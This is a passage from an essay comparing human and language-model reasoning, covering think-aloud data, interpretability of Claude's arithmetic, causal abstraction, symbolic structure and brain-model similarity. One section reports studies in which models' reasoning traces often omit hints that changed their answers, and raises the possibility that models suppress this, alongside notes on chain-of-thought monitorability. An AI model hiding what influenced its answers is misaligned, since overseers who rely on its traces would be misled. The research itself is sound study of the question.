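These models only partly meet Pylyshyn's requirement of a matching pattern of difficulty. Much of their ordering of problems from easy to hard matches ours, which is evidence that the problems make the same demands on both, but not yet that both meet those demands by the same procedure. Models also seem to control their effort differently, at least on ARC puzzles. People who spend longer than others on a puzzle are more likely to have solved it, whereas an unusually long trace is a reason to check the model's answer.

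## Do people and models go through the same steps?

Two pupils can find the same sums hard and still work them out differently. A teacher can check by looking at their working or asking them how they did it. Researchers can do the same with people and with language models, and in a model they can also change an internal state and see what happens to the answer. This intermediate-state evidence bears more directly on strong equivalence than evidence about which problems are hard, but only if the working, the explanations and the researchers' labels for internal states are accurate.

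### Do models mention the hints they use?

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the question comes with a remark that a professor favours C. The remark almost certainly changed the answer, so a complete reasoning trace would mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

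*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open models and 498 questions. The rate at which traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of judging acknowledgment gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

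A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But final answers also leave out much else. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) found that evaluating earlier work made up 18.8% of the steps in traces but only 5.4% of those in final answers. The trace is therefore better than the final answer for comparison with a person thinking aloud.

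The strongest current models are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness differently, and that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests.

### People misreport their reasons too

In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and even after persistent questioning slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem,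 but all of them said it had helped them and the swinging cord hadn't.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, retell this story and add new experiments. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Hardly any students gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings, and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

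A model that acknowledges 40% of its hints doesn't look especially inhuman beside these results. But Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they questioned people afterwards, while the models in Young's experiment wrote their traces as they worked. A professor's opinion is also much easier to notice than the position of a stocking, so a student who followed it would probably know, though she might not admit it. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would need people to think aloud while taking the same test with the same hints.

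Models can also learn to report some of their reasons. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option, then asked them how much each feature had counted. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50, and training on examples of accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. *Self-Interpretability* says the trained models report their weights about as accurately as people do. However, the first round of training may have taught the models facts about their own preferences, which they could then recall without observing any decision. People may do this too. Someone who says that price matters most to her may be recalling a fact about herself rather than observing how she chose.

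### Spoken thoughts and written traces

Thinking aloud during a task avoids some of these problems, as Ericsson and Simon argued. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) offers some support. In that study, an automated search for theories of people's decisions found theories with a different structure and better predictions when it used what people said as well as what they chose.

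Speaking doesn't seem to contribute much to people's reasoning, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2011 analysis of 94 studies, in which simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy. A person who is asked to be quiet keeps thinking, but a model that loses its reasoning trace on a hard problem may lose intermediate results it needed.

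*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* compares about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 human think-aloud reports on 30 problems that the models also attempted. The models' traces contained nearly all of the 28 elements of reasoning the researchers looked for, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal, but the order differed from people's. Models most often began building a solution before setting out the problem, while people diagnosing a fault or analysing a case usually began with its relevant features. When the researchers told models to follow the order found in successful traces, the strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, but weaker ones lost accuracy. The difference in order therefore seems to matter, at least for some models.

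We also need to know how much one person's steps resemble another's. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They used language-processing software to transcribe the recordings and turn them into graphs. Newell and Simon had done this by hand, which limited how many people they could study.

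### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To trace steps that a model doesn't write down, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute consists of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers then drew graphs showing which features had strengthened which others in producing an answer.

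For 36 + 59, Claude used two paths at once. One path used approximate values of the numbers to estimate the sum at around 92. The other used only the final digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 strengthened features for answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give 95. This works whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5. Neither path carries a 1, because the estimate already distinguishes 95 from 85.

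When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Like the students' remarks about Tide, this explanation is plausible but describes something that didn't happen. Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, and learned to add by predicting answers, so the two wouldn't necessarily match. However, Claude gave this explanation after the answer, and a model that writes out the carrying first may use it to get the answer.

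Rough and exact arithmetic can be separate in people as well. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a patient with brain damage who could no longer tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong, but immediately rejected 2 + 2 = 9. Healthy adults also reject a wrong sum faster when it is further from the right one. So people memorise exact facts and also have a sense of roughly how large a sum should be. But this isn't evidence that they reach 95 by combining an estimate with a last digit. Many adults say that they add 60 and take away 1, or add the tens first, so the schoolbook method isn't the only one people use.

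People's reports about their own arithmetic are also sometimes wrong. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave children problems like 18 + 5 − 5, which can be solved without calculation because the 5s cancel. Most of the children began answering too fast to have done the calculation, but still said that they had added and subtracted. They reported the shortcut only later. Claude's method of addition may be unlike ours, but both Claude and people can describe a method different from the one they used.

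The example of the capital of the state containing Dallas looks more familiar. Besides replacing Texas with California, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas. This weakened the features for Texas but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, as their graph had predicted. They had settled the labels before measuring these effects, which makes the result more convincing. However, a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also operated. A trace reading "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would accurately describe the two-step route but omit the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) makes the general point that a written chain may correspond to only one of several pathways.

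Claude also plans ahead. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and changing them changed how that line ended. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, so we can't assume that the steps they found are typical.

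### Swapping states between two runs

Replacing Texas with California is an informal use of a method called causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be using and decide which part of the network should hold each of the algorithm's variables. They then copy the state of one of those parts from one run into another. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should change in the same way the algorithm's output would.

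Suppose a network sees four letters and has to say whether the questions "Do the first two letters match?" and "Do the last two letters match?" have the same answer. One candidate algorithm answers each question separately and then compares the answers.

| Run | Letters | First two match? | Last two match? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| Run 2 | A D B B | No | Yes | No |
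| Run 1 with one state from run 2 | A A B C | No (from run 2) | No | Yes |

In the last row, the researcher has copied the network's supposed answer to "First two match?" from run 2 into run 1. The algorithm predicts that the output will now be yes, although it was no in both original runs. A rival algorithm might store only the first letter and do everything else in one later step. The first letter is A in both runs, so under the rival algorithm, copying it would leave the output at no. The swap therefore distinguishes two algorithms that give the same answers on every ordinary input. Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction.

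A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers apply a reversible map *φ* to the network's internal vectors from the two runs, *h*₁ and *h*₂. They then copy some of the numbers in *φ*(*h*₂) into *φ*(*h*₁) and apply *φ*⁻¹ to the result before letting the network finish. The usual way of finding *φ* is problematic because researchers train it to make the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts.

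Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if *φ* can be any reversible map. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every output. Roughly, this works because each input then leaves a distinct vector. A complicated enough map can recognise both inputs from their vectors and send the mixture to some vector that produces the predicted output. The fit therefore comes from the map, much as it came from the labels in Putnam's example of a rock that runs every program.

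Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With flexible maps, the swaps had the predicted effect essentially every time, even in untrained language models. These models couldn't do the task at all, so they can't have been using an algorithm for it.

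Two restrictions restore most of the method's value. One is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of vectors but not bend it. In one Pythia model, linear maps fitted the algorithm only as the model learned the task during training. But networks may store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. These maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right.

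The other restriction is to test the map on material unlike that used to fit it. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, so they had not captured a general rule for finding the recipient. Running every analysis on an untrained copy of the network would also help, because if the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the fit is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

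Even a well-tested result about a model's algorithm applies only to the model. Evidence that people use the same algorithm still has to come from what they say, how long they take and the mistakes they make.

### Are there symbols inside?

Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that these abilities go together because thoughts have parts that can change places, as the words in a sentence can. They concluded that a neural network model of the mind can explain this link only if its states also have such parts, in which case it is just another way of building a symbol system.

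Paul Smolensky's answer was to show how a list of numbers could have parts. Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3). Adding them gives (3, 4), whichever animal does the chasing. Smolensky gave each position in the sentence a vector too, multiplied every word by its position, and added up the products:

*T* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is a word, *r*ᵢ is its position, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. If the subject position is (1, 0) and the object position is (0, 1), then, leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1, 1, 3) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 3, 2, 1). With less tidy vectors, each number in the result depends on both words, but a simple calculation can still recover them. Smolensky thought that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the words aren't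 really present in such a sum, as they are on a page, and so can't cause anything.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues looked for this structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it. They studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short programs and rewrote sentences. For each task, they fitted Smolensky's formula, followed by a linear map, to the model's internal vectors. They then replaced the problem's vectors in every layer with the fitted versions and let the model answer. On each task, its average accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal.

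They also edited single parts of the sum. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. When the model then put the sentence into the present tense, it described the economists as polite instead of the tourists for 98% of edits of this kind. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is a good reply to Fodor and McLaughlin, because changing a part of the sum has the same effect as changing a word.

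The study also holds up well against Sutter's problem, because the formula is too rigid to fit anything at all. In small networks trained to rearrange letters, a version that left out the letters' positions failed. The formula could also predict vectors for words in positions that were new to it. If a network stored each combination of word and position separately, no method of placing three such words could beat guessing, which succeeds one time in six. When the formula had to place several new combinations, it did substantially better than guessing on every task except arithmetic.

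However, the researchers supplied the positions themselves, using a separate procedure for each task to work out, for instance, which noun "polite" described. The formula therefore describes how the model stores a sentence's structure but not the steps it takes to find that structure. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to biologists who describe a finished feather without studying how it grows.

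They think the results favour Smolensky over both sides of the original dispute. In one test, they trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the vector that gpt-oss-20b produces at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the model's own vectors, but 96% from the formula's cleaner versions. The model's vectors seem to contain the symbolic structure plus some noise. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports McCoy's comparison to a pointillist painting, in which a pattern appears only when you step back from the dots.

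Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an explanation of why the two abilities *must* go together. That part of their challenge remains, because in neural networks they sometimes don't. In an earlier experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop structured representations only for the combinations in their training data. A large language model is trained on so many combinations that this weakness would rarely show. A child hears far less language, so if children handle new combinations reliably, something other than the amount of language they hear must explain it.

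## Do brains and models represent problems alike?

Researchers can rarely alter a person's internal states as they can a model's, but they can record a person's brain activity during a task and compare it with the internal states of a model given the same task. The brain recording may consist of voltages at 64 electrodes and the model's internal states of thousands of numbers, and no electrode corresponds to any particular number. Researchers commonly get around this mismatch in two ways.

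Representational similarity analysis measures how much the responses to different items differ within a brain and within a model, then compares the two sets of differences. Suppose a person's brain responses to a cat and a dog differ by 2 units, to a cat and a hammer by 8, and to a dog and a hammer by 9. In a model, the same three differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The correlation between the two lists is 0.99, because in both systems the responses to the cat and the dog are similar and the response to the hammer is different.

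An encoding model predicts the activity at one place in the brain from the numbers an AI model uses to represent things. Suppose the AI model represents a dog as (1, 0), a hammer as (0, 1) and a dog carrying a hammer as (1, 1). If a spot in the brain has a response of 3 to the dog and 1 to the hammer, a researcher can fit the weights 3 and 1, predict a response of 4 to the dog carrying the hammer, and compare that with the measured response. With many items, the score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to items she didn't use for fitting.

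The two methods can disagree because an encoding model can give most of the AI model's numbers a weight near zero, while representational similarity, in its usual form, counts all of them. An encoding model may therefore do well even if only a small part of the AI model resembles the brain.

### Completing patterns

Most such comparisons use people listening to stories or looking at pictures. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, chose a task closer to reasoning. They showed 25 people rows of eight icons with the last one missing, such as "star star star guitar star star star ?", and offered four possible answers. Each row followed one of eight patterns (AAABAAAB in this example). Eight open language models got the same problems in words. People answered correctly 83% of the time, and the three largest models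 between 75 and 82%. Phi-4, a smaller model, scored 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

While people studied the rows, electrodes recorded their brain activity each time their eyes rested on an icon. The eight patterns form 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the brain responses differed and how much a model's internal states differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. They used the layer of each model that best separated the patterns, which they chose without looking at the brain data. At the front of the head, the correlation averaged 0.61 across the models. When the researchers tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the pattern labels to the brain responses, only about 1% gave a correlation at least that high. In recordings from just before each problem, when people were resting, the correlation was 0.02.

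The correlation of 0.61 is for brain data averaged across participants. For individual participants, the correlation with the models averaged 0.19, compared with 0.24 for the correlation with the average of all the other participants. As far as we can tell from these noisy recordings, the models therefore resembled an individual almost as closely as other people did.

The study lacks a comparison with a system that clearly works differently. AAABAAAB contains two different icons and ABCDEEDC contains five, so a program that only counted different icons would also find some patterns more alike than others. Pinier and colleagues admit that they haven't ruled out this explanation. People also looked at the icons for longer in some patterns than in others, which may have affected the recordings.

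Phi-4's results also suggest that what the models had in common with the brains wasn't enough to complete the patterns. Phi-4 failed most of the problems, but its match with individual brains was in the same narrow range as the other models' (0.15 to 0.21).

### Learning new games

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a richer task. Thirty-two people played simple video games in a brain scanner without knowing the rules. Coloured squares moved around a grid, and players had to discover which ones to collect, push or avoid. Eight reasoning models played the same games from text descriptions of the grid.

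The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, whereas conventional game-learning programs needed far more. After the first win, people won again in a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their whole winning route, even when their reasoning trace had mentioned a shorter one.

For the brain comparison, the researchers gave the models descriptions of what each person had seen and used the models' internal states to predict the scans. The predictions correlated best with the scans in visual areas, at 0.07 to 0.10. The best conventional program stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the scans, but much of that variation is noise that no model could predict. Researchers usually estimate the noise by showing people the same thing twice, but that wasn't possible here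 because no two games went the same way.

The match probably doesn't come from planning. Botos and colleagues recorded each model's state at the end of the description, before it had written anything, and cleared its memory between steps. The match changed little when they told the model more about how such games work or cut the record of earlier moves to a tenth of its length. It got much worse when they shuffled the order of the model's states, so the states were tracking what was happening in the game at that moment. Botos and colleagues conclude that they measured a similarity in representation, not in learning or planning.

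That is more careful than their conference abstract, *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, which emphasised "theory-coding regions" and said the results help explain the principles behind human-like learning and planning. Even the full paper calls reasoning models "compelling computational accounts of human learning and decision making". That claim has some support from the behavioural results but very little from the brain scans. A medium-sized Qwen model best predicted brain activity, but a different model played most like a person.

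### What else could produce a match?

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people reading and listening. GPT-2 predicted the brain responses best and came close to the limit set by noise. Some untrained networks also did fairly well. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues later found that, in one of the datasets, the untrained networks predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and position in the passage could predict. If brain activity changes steadily as someone reads, any system whose numbers also change with position will predict some of it. Most of the trained models' success came from such features together with the meanings of single words.

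Researchers can guard against this by testing the simple features separately. Botos and colleagues allowed for button presses, the time elapsed, and which game and level the person was playing. They also ran untrained copies of their networks, which did more than six times worse than the trained ones, so the match depends on something the models learned. Another useful test would be to predict the same scans from a plain list of the squares and their positions.

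A good overall score can also hide what two systems share. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compared general models with models specialised for action, again using scans of people playing video games. The specialised models matched the brain mainly through information about actions, and information about reasoning added nothing. The raw prediction scores didn't reveal this difference between the two kinds of model.

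Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, make a more general objection. They argue that researchers often reason like this:

1. If a model does what people do, it will correlate with human brain activity or behaviour.
2. The model correlates with human brain activity or behaviour.
3. Therefore the model does what people do.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the second statement could be true for some other reason. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical and always show the same time, though one runs on cogs and the other on a microchip. You can't learn about the cogs by opening the digital clock. The example shows how multiple realizability limits what we can infer about mechanisms from matching behavior. Guest and Martin also complain that researchers apply the rule selectively.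 When an image-recognition network mistakes a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs adjusting, not that it works differently from us.

Guest and Martin are right that a match can't prove a shared mechanism. As with fluent answers, its value as evidence depends on how often systems with different mechanisms would match equally well. The clocks always do, and systems compared on eight patterns that differ in their number of icons may do so quite often. Untrained networks and simple features are examples of such systems, so testing them helps show how often this happens.

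Critics can count the absence of a correlation with brain activity against a model only if a model that worked like a person would show one and the recordings were good enough to detect it. In the pattern study, participants' recordings barely resembled each other, so a low score for a model would have meant little.

### Do capable models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a reason to expect brains and models to be alike. They propose that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, whatever data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same reality, and a good enough learner would infer that reality from either.

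Their idealised argument concerns a network that learns which things occur together. Such a network can end up with vectors *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) for two things *a* and *b* such that

*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log[P(*a*, *b*)/(P(*a*)P(*b*))] + a constant.

If *a* and *b* each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, the logarithm of the ratio is log 4, or about 1.4, and the network represents them as similar. Pictures would occur together exactly as often as their descriptions if every event had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared either. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would then learn the same similarities.

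Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues note that words may not capture the experience of watching a total eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore also tested real networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more alike. They then compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, and measured the share of items on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives 0.01.

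Several groups have since tested whether this is convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, partly because they have more layers to pick the best match from. They corrected for this by measuring the scores they got from pairing pictures with the wrong captions. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

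Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours goes far. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable only if they lengthened the lists of neighbours in proportion. On reasoning and knowledge tests, recent language models also no longer followed the trend of becoming more like vision models.

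Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that these studies disagree partly because they test different things. An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can itself remove a trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

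The change of scale can't fully explain Koepke's result, though, because two vision models or two language models still shared 35 to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. Pictures and text seem to lead networks to similar broad categories but different fine distinctions.

Even clear convergence would not show what caused it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but concedes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that developers may be steering their systems towards human-like representations because they want the systems to perform like people.

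If brains share the representation that models are approaching, better models should also be more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) aims to test this prediction. The evidence is mixed. Pinier and colleagues cite a story-listening study in which models that performed better also matched the brain better. But in their own study, the two most accurate models weren't the closest to the brain, and in the game study, larger models didn't consistently predict the scans better than smaller ones.

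The hypothesis is also limited to representations. Two systems could share them and still use them differently, just as two drivers with the same map may plan their routes differently.

### Reasoning without language

Many of the best-known matches between brain activity and language models were found in people who were reading or listening. These matches may not tell us much about reasoning, because understanding language and reasoning seem to depend on largely separate parts of the human brain.

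Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, first identified each participant's language areas as those that responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Participants then solved logic problems in the scanner. Some worked out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Others judged arguments such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow. The block is yellow. So the block is not large." This is harder than using the same first premise to get from "The block is large" to "The block is not yellow". The language areas responded little or not at all to the extra demands of reasoning. Finding rules engaged a network that people use for many kinds of difficult task, and deduction engaged still other areas.

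Comparing hard arguments with easy ones would not reveal the use of language if people relied on it equally for both. Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two people, S.A. and G.S., who had severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both did no better than chance at understanding sentences, yet they could work out the number rules and scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on puzzles that involve finding the missing shape in a grid. They couldn't attempt the verbal arguments, so this is weaker evidence about deduction. The results also leave open whether children need language to learn to reason, since both people had lost their language as adults.

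Other evidence points mostly the same way. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* found that using magnetic stimulation to inhibit part of Broca's area, a region important for grammar, made people worse at reasoning about the grammar of sentences but not at deduction. In contrast, *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, which combined the results of many brain-scanning studies, found that deduction consistently involves the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. But areas for language and for general mental effort lie side by side there, and combining results from different people can blur them. Kean and colleagues avoided this by mapping these areas separately in each person.

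A system trained on text may still be able to reason. People were reasoning when they wrote its training text, and a network may need more than grammar to predict what they wrote, just as the Othello network needed a record of the board. MIT's *Separating logic and language* reports Kean's suggestion that the differences between brains and language models could help in designing future models. Researchers could also look for the same separation inside a model by disabling the parts that handle grammar and checking whether it can still solve the number puzzles. If it could not, its reasoning would depend on language in a way that S.A.'s and G.S.'s does not.

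Reasoning traces may be another difference between brains and models, since S.A. and G.S. kept track of a puzzle without sentences. But a model may use the sentences in its trace only the way people use diagrams.
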